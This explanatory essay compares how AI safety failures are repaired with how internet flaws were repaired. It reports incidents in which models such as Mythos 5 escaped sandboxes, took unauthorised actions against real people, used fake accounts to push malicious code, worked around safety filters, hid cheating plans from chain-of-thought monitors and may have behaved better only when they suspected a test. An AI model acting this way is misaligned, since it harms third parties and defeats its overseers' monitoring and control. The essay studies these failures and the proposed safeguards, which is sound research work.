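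AI looks no better than the older technologies on who pays, and perhaps worse on visibility. Its main advantage is that one company can repair a model on its own servers. Alice's assistant becomes safer when its developer improves the model, even if every rival does nothing. In the adoption model, a developer in this position gains a lot by acting alone and only a little more when others follow, so it has little reason to wait.

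David Clark, who set out the internet's design goals in 1988, also expects AI to be less prone to lock-in. In an interview reported in *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (Woods, 2026), Clark contrasts AI companies with Facebook. People have to join Facebook to reach its users, but "not everybody has to be on ChatGPT", because Alice can use Claude while Bob uses Gemini. He therefore doubts that one company will take the whole market. He also thinks governments are responding to AI within a few years instead of decades because they realise they regulated the internet too late.

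Clark's other lessons are about what the internet's designers left out. The designers never fully solved identity, and he thinks people now have to decide how to identify AI agents and whether anyone can sue when an agent does harm. They also left out payments. In 1995 an economist told Clark that he had "screwed up the money routing protocols" by not designing any. Companies such as Facebook filled the gap and built enormous businesses on it. A market with several competing models could still come to depend on one company's system for identity or payments, and that system would have the network effects that the models lack.

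### Replacing a model as a repair

Anthropic's Mythos models show how quickly a company can respond to a failure. Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) but stricter safeguards against misuse. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had gone far beyond its instructions in a hacking exercise.

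Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

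Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, five months after Mythos 5. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes tests that used a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other files and systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model.

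If the figures reflect how the models behave in real use, Anthropic reduced a serious problem by more than 90% in less time than a standards committee might take to revise a draft. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so it may have stayed in the sandbox partly because it thought it was being watched.

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion would have to explain. Suppose the new training had not changed the model's underlying tendency to leave the sandbox, and suspicion stopped it in a share *s* of the scenarios in which it would otherwise have left. Then

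39 × (1 − s) = 3.1

and *s* is about 0.92. Suspicion would have to change the model's behaviour in 92 per cent of those scenarios to account for the whole improvement.

Published measures of suspicion fall on both sides of that figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's automated audit, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. If suspicion had prevented 43 per cent of sandbox violations, the rate would have fallen only to 22 per cent, and better training would have to explain most of the improvement. But AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If suspicion always kept the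 model in the sandbox, that would be enough to explain the whole fall.

Neither figure comes from the sandbox test, and a model can suspect a test without behaving any differently. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Researchers could estimate this by repeating the same scenarios with the model's internal signs of suspicion suppressed. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. The improvement is probably partly real, since Anthropic had strong reasons to train against this behaviour, but the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent may overstate it.

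Replacing a model doesn't always remove the old one. When Fable 5.2 blocks a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic answers with an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Customers can also resist a replacement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Still, OpenAI could remove GPT-4o on its own, while no single organization could remove IPv4 from the internet.

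### Failures that developers miss

A company has to notice a problem before it can fix it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. AISI published very different findings eight weeks later.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, but it had not removed them or foreseen how much they would matter.

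Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another failure, which went unnoticed for months. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real computer system during a hacking test. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed this one. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

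Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Central control helps greatly here, because a company that runs its own models can record what they do and search the records later. No one has comparable records of every forged email or hijacked route. But Claude is itself an Anthropic model, so it could share the blind spots of the models it reviewed.

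A failure that is rare in testing can also happen many times once a model is widely used. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and Anthropic found these in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. At just under that rate, a billion completions would include almost 100,000 such cases. Most of the cases may have been harmless, and Anthropic found no sign in its monitoring that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

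How much reassurance to take from a test is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models may suspect tests more often than it believes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the company that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. However, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he describes Anthropic's decisions about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold as "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are good.

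### Other obstacles to repair

Downloadable models are the hardest to repair because their developers can't recall or update copies that people already have. Most users will move to a better model, so releasing one still protects people who want a safer one. But someone who wants to write malware can keep using the old model for its weak safeguards.

Competition can discourage a company from fixing its AI system even when it is free to do so. If a safety feature makes a model slower or less capable, customers may switch to a rival, while much of the feature's benefit goes to people who use neither model. *Security Mindset* (2022), a security tester's essay on what two decades of software failures can teach AI researchers, reports that support from an organisation's leaders was the best predictor of how many flaws its software had. Markets often gave those leaders little reason to care. TJX,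 an American retailer, paid millions of dollars in fines after one of the largest data breaches in history, but its share price soon recovered.

Suppose five companies each have a 2 per cent chance of releasing a model that causes a disaster, and these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If four of the companies each reduce their risk to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to 2.4 per cent, even though the fifth does nothing. Path signatures for routing gave early adopters much less protection. But the four companies cannot reduce the total below 2 per cent, however much they spend, because the fifth company's risk remains. Everyone is exposed to the least careful developer, so a law or an agreement could still be necessary even though each company can act alone.

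The architecture that AI models share is harder to change than any one model. Nearly all leading language models descend from the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, and companies have since bought chips, written software and trained engineers to run it efficiently. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Neural networks made slow progress for decades, partly because the computers of the time suited them poorly. A safer architecture that ran badly on today's chips would face the same disadvantage.

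*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) suggests that early choices can also persist from one model to the next. Decisions about training data, safety rules and which instructions take priority may leave "foundational imprints" that developers pass on to later systems. This is plausible, since companies reuse data and often train new models on the output of old ones. But Jedlička offers the idea as a way to think about AI's future and does not measure how strong the imprints are. The fall in sandbox violations, if it is real, suggests that at least some imprints are easy to remove.

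Large changes can also spread quickly when they make models more capable. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Within about a year, every leading developer had a reasoning model. Their investment in transformers was no obstacle, because the new method used the same chips and much of the same software. AI can also rewrite software that ties a company to one design, as it did for the JavaScript runtime Bun. It would be much harder to get developers to adopt a new paradigm that improved safety but not performance.

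The most important difference between AI and the internet is that AI could cause irreversible harm. When Pakistan Telecom diverted YouTube's traffic, engineers restored it in about two hours. The internet's flaws have cost a lot of money, but people have always been able to repair the network afterwards. If a highly capable model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, or copied itself to computers its developer did not control, releasing a better model five months later would not undo the damage. People disagree about how likely such events are, but being able to replace models easily would do little to limit harm that happens faster than developers can respond.

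### Security mindset or trial and error

Researchers disagree about whether to approach alignment like computer security, in which one overlooked flaw can defeat the whole system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote its two 2017 dialogues, distinguishes a *security mindset* from ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid engineer thinks of possible attacks and blocks each one. For example, the engineer might encrypt a website's list of passwords in case someone steals it, but an attacker could still steal the key. An engineer with a security mindset tries to make the system depend on fewer assumptions. This engineer might have the website store only a scrambled form of each password, so that security no longer depends on the list staying secret. The website can compare the scrambled form with what a user types, but can't easily turn it back into the password.

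Yudkowsky wants AI developers to have a short, clear argument for why a system is safe, with as few assumptions as possible, rather than a long list of attacks that failed.

*Security Mindset* gives an example of what can happen without a security mindset. A client's website let attackers insert their own code into pages that other people would view. Every year a tester reported the flaw, the client added a more complicated filter to block the latest attack, and the tester found a way around it. The proper solution was to convert whatever visitors typed into a form that browsers would display as text and never run as code. The essay admits that the software industry needed a great many failures before it understood this solution. Its author fears that AI researchers will not get as many chances, because the first serious failure could be fatal.

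Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejected the comparison in his 2023 essay *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argued that machine learning is unlike computer security or rocket engineering, so intuitions from those fields may mislead us. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a transformer usually does little harm, whereas swapping two parts of a rocket would probably destroy it. Researchers can also fine-tune copies of a model on different tasks and add the resulting weight changes together to get one model that is better at several of the tasks, but nobody would expect to improve a cipher by adding together the changes from two others.

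Pope's examples are good evidence that neural networks tolerate a lot of crude interference, but weaker evidence that they withstand deliberate attacks. Swapping layers is an arbitrary change, whereas an attacker searches for an input that works, and the same kind of network that survives a swap can follow a malicious instruction in an email. Pope's objection therefore applies better to the worry that small training mistakes will make alignment fail than to prompt injection or jailbreaks. The hardest case is a model that itself looks for ways around its developers' controls. Yudkowsky thinks developers have to plan for such a model, while Pope thinks ordinary training is much less likely to produce one.

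In his 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposes a way to proceed without settling this dispute. He compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, in which the child will probably aim badly but barriers along the gutters can keep the ball on course. Developers would fine-tune a model and repeatedly check it for misalignment by studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in fine-tuning and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release and return to this process if they saw further signs.

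Bowman thinks that about six good, largely independent checks should catch any dangerous misalignment in a model of roughly human ability, though he does not expect any single check to be reliable. He gives a small example in which Anthropic noticed that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were exploiting loopholes in coding tests, and partly corrected this by adjusting the fine-tuning.

The plan's success depends on how often training goes wrong and how often the checks notice. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model and *d* the chance that the checks catch it. If well-aligned models always pass, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

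p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model and the checks catch 99 per cent of those models, only about 1 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned. If nine in ten attempts produce a misaligned model, the share rises to 8 per cent. If the checks also catch only half of the misaligned models, it rises to 82 per cent.

Bowman recognises that repeating the process can make the checks less effective. Each time developers change the training until the warning signs disappear, they may be selecting a model that hides its misalignment better, which lowers *d* in the formula. He thinks developers with many excellent checks might safely repeat the process thousands of times, but with two or three, even a handful of attempts could be too many. He also expects the plan to stop working once models become far better than people at reasoning about AI safety,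 because they might evade the checks in ways no human tester had considered.

Bowman wrote in 2025 that "we have not yet failed badly at alignment." The incidents of 2026 do not clearly refute him, since the harm was limited and Anthropic trained a better-behaved successor within months. But they exposed a weakness in the plan, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 even though it had already described the underlying faults in earlier models. Warning signs help only if developers change course in response, and a company in a race has reason to tolerate them.

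A security mindset and trial and error are less opposed than they seem. A security mindset is most valuable where a single failure could be irreversible, while trial and error works well where failures are small and visible. The internet's engineers relied on trial and error throughout, which produced both TCP/IP and its flaws.

### Readable reasoning

AI has at least one safety property that nobody planned, and a new architecture could remove it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a *chain of thought*. If Alice's AI assistant writes that deleting all her meetings would be the quickest way to clear Thursday afternoon, a second program can read this and stop the deletion.

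*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning can be informative. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before producing the next token. To solve a problem that needs more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on hard enough tasks at least some of its reasoning has to pass through the text. On easier tasks it may write out its reasoning without needing to, and the text can leave out what actually led to the answer.

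Ordinary training choices can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. When they penalised this enough, the model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and continued to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues also worry that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could gradually turn the reasoning from readable English into shorthand that people can't follow.

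A change of architecture could remove the written reasoning altogether. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta described a model called Coconut, which feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of converting them into a word. This is commercially attractive because the numbers can carry far more information. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. A model would use only part of this capacity, but it might still reason faster or better than one that has to put everything into words. People could no longer read its reasoning without new tools to interpret the numbers.

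Readable reasoning is already an imperfect safeguard, and AISI concluded in its December 2026 article that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when choosing an architecture. A developer can follow this advice without waiting for others. But if a model with hidden reasoning proved much more capable, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable could lose customers. Once companies had redesigned chips and software around the new architecture, going back would be more expensive. Readable reasoning is the best example in AI of a property that developers can easily protect now but might struggle to restore later.

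### The risk of choosing the wrong standard

A shared standard could stop companies from sacrificing safety to compete, but it could also lock in a poor design. Britain's railways are an example. In the 1840s most lines had rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, but the Great Western Railway used a gauge of just over 7 feet, so trains could not cross between the two networks. Broad-gauge engines performed better in a royal commission's trials, but the commission recommended the narrower gauge, which had several times as much track. The Gauge Act of 1846 then required the narrower gauge for most new passenger lines. Jedlička uses the Act to show how one political decision can determine the path of a whole industry.

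Parliament may still have chosen well, because a single network was probably worth more than faster engines. The Great Western took until 1892 to convert its last broad-gauge track, and the cost would have been greater if Britain had waited another twenty years to choose a standard. So when the main problem is incompatibility, it can be right to set a standard early, even if it isn't the best technology.

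Incompatibility is a large problem for agent protocols but a small one for model alignment. Two assistants can exchange email even if their safety training differs. Early standards are therefore easier to justify for how agents identify themselves, or how software labels untrusted text, than for how companies train their models. If a 2022 law had required the best alignment method of the time, every company might have had to rely on shallow refusal training.

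Regulators can reduce this risk by specifying a result and leaving the method open. A rule meant to keep reasoning readable could require models to think in English, but that would prohibit Coconut and any safer later architecture that did not use words. The rule could instead require developers to show that their monitors catch a certain share of deliberately planted misbehaviour, however the model reasons. This leaves room for better designs, though it depends on tests that a model may recognise. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to plan from the start for replacing the measures a rule relies on, as well as adjusting its thresholds.

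### Designs meant to be safe from the start

Some researchers would prefer to move away from the current approach to AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Neither would be trained to please people or to achieve results through its actions.

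A Scientist AI would consider many theories at once and weight each by how probable it is. To judge whether an action is dangerous, it would calculate

P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose a company asks whether an agent should run a program. The most probable theory, with a weight of 0.7, implies no risk. A second, with a weight of 0.2, implies a 1 per cent risk, and a third, with a weight of 0.1, implies a 50 per cent risk. The weighted risk is 0 + 0.002 + 0.05, or 5.2 per cent. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would approve the program, while a Scientist AI with a limit of 1 per cent would block it.

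The proposal was a research plan, not a working system. It still requires somebody to define harm, which is part of what makes alignment hard. The calculation is only as good as the theories the system has generated, and considering enough of them could take a lot of computing power. People could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out each answer.

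Competition is probably the largest obstacle to using a Scientist AI in place of agents, because customers pay for systems that get things done. Multics and OSI both lost to rivals that were simpler or arrived sooner. But Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks the actions of ordinary agents. One company could adopt this without replacing its existing models or waiting for its competitors, much as a website could adopt HTTPS. The guardrail would be a retrofit, and it would have to be fast enough that customers did not mind the delay.

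David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for stronger evidence in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system's actions satisfy that statement. This resembles the proofs engineers now use for some software. It looks most practical for narrow tasks such as controlling a power grid, where engineers can describe the equipment and the acceptable limits fairly exactly. For an assistant that answers email, engineers would need a model of how people react to what it writes. A proof based on a poor model could give false confidence.
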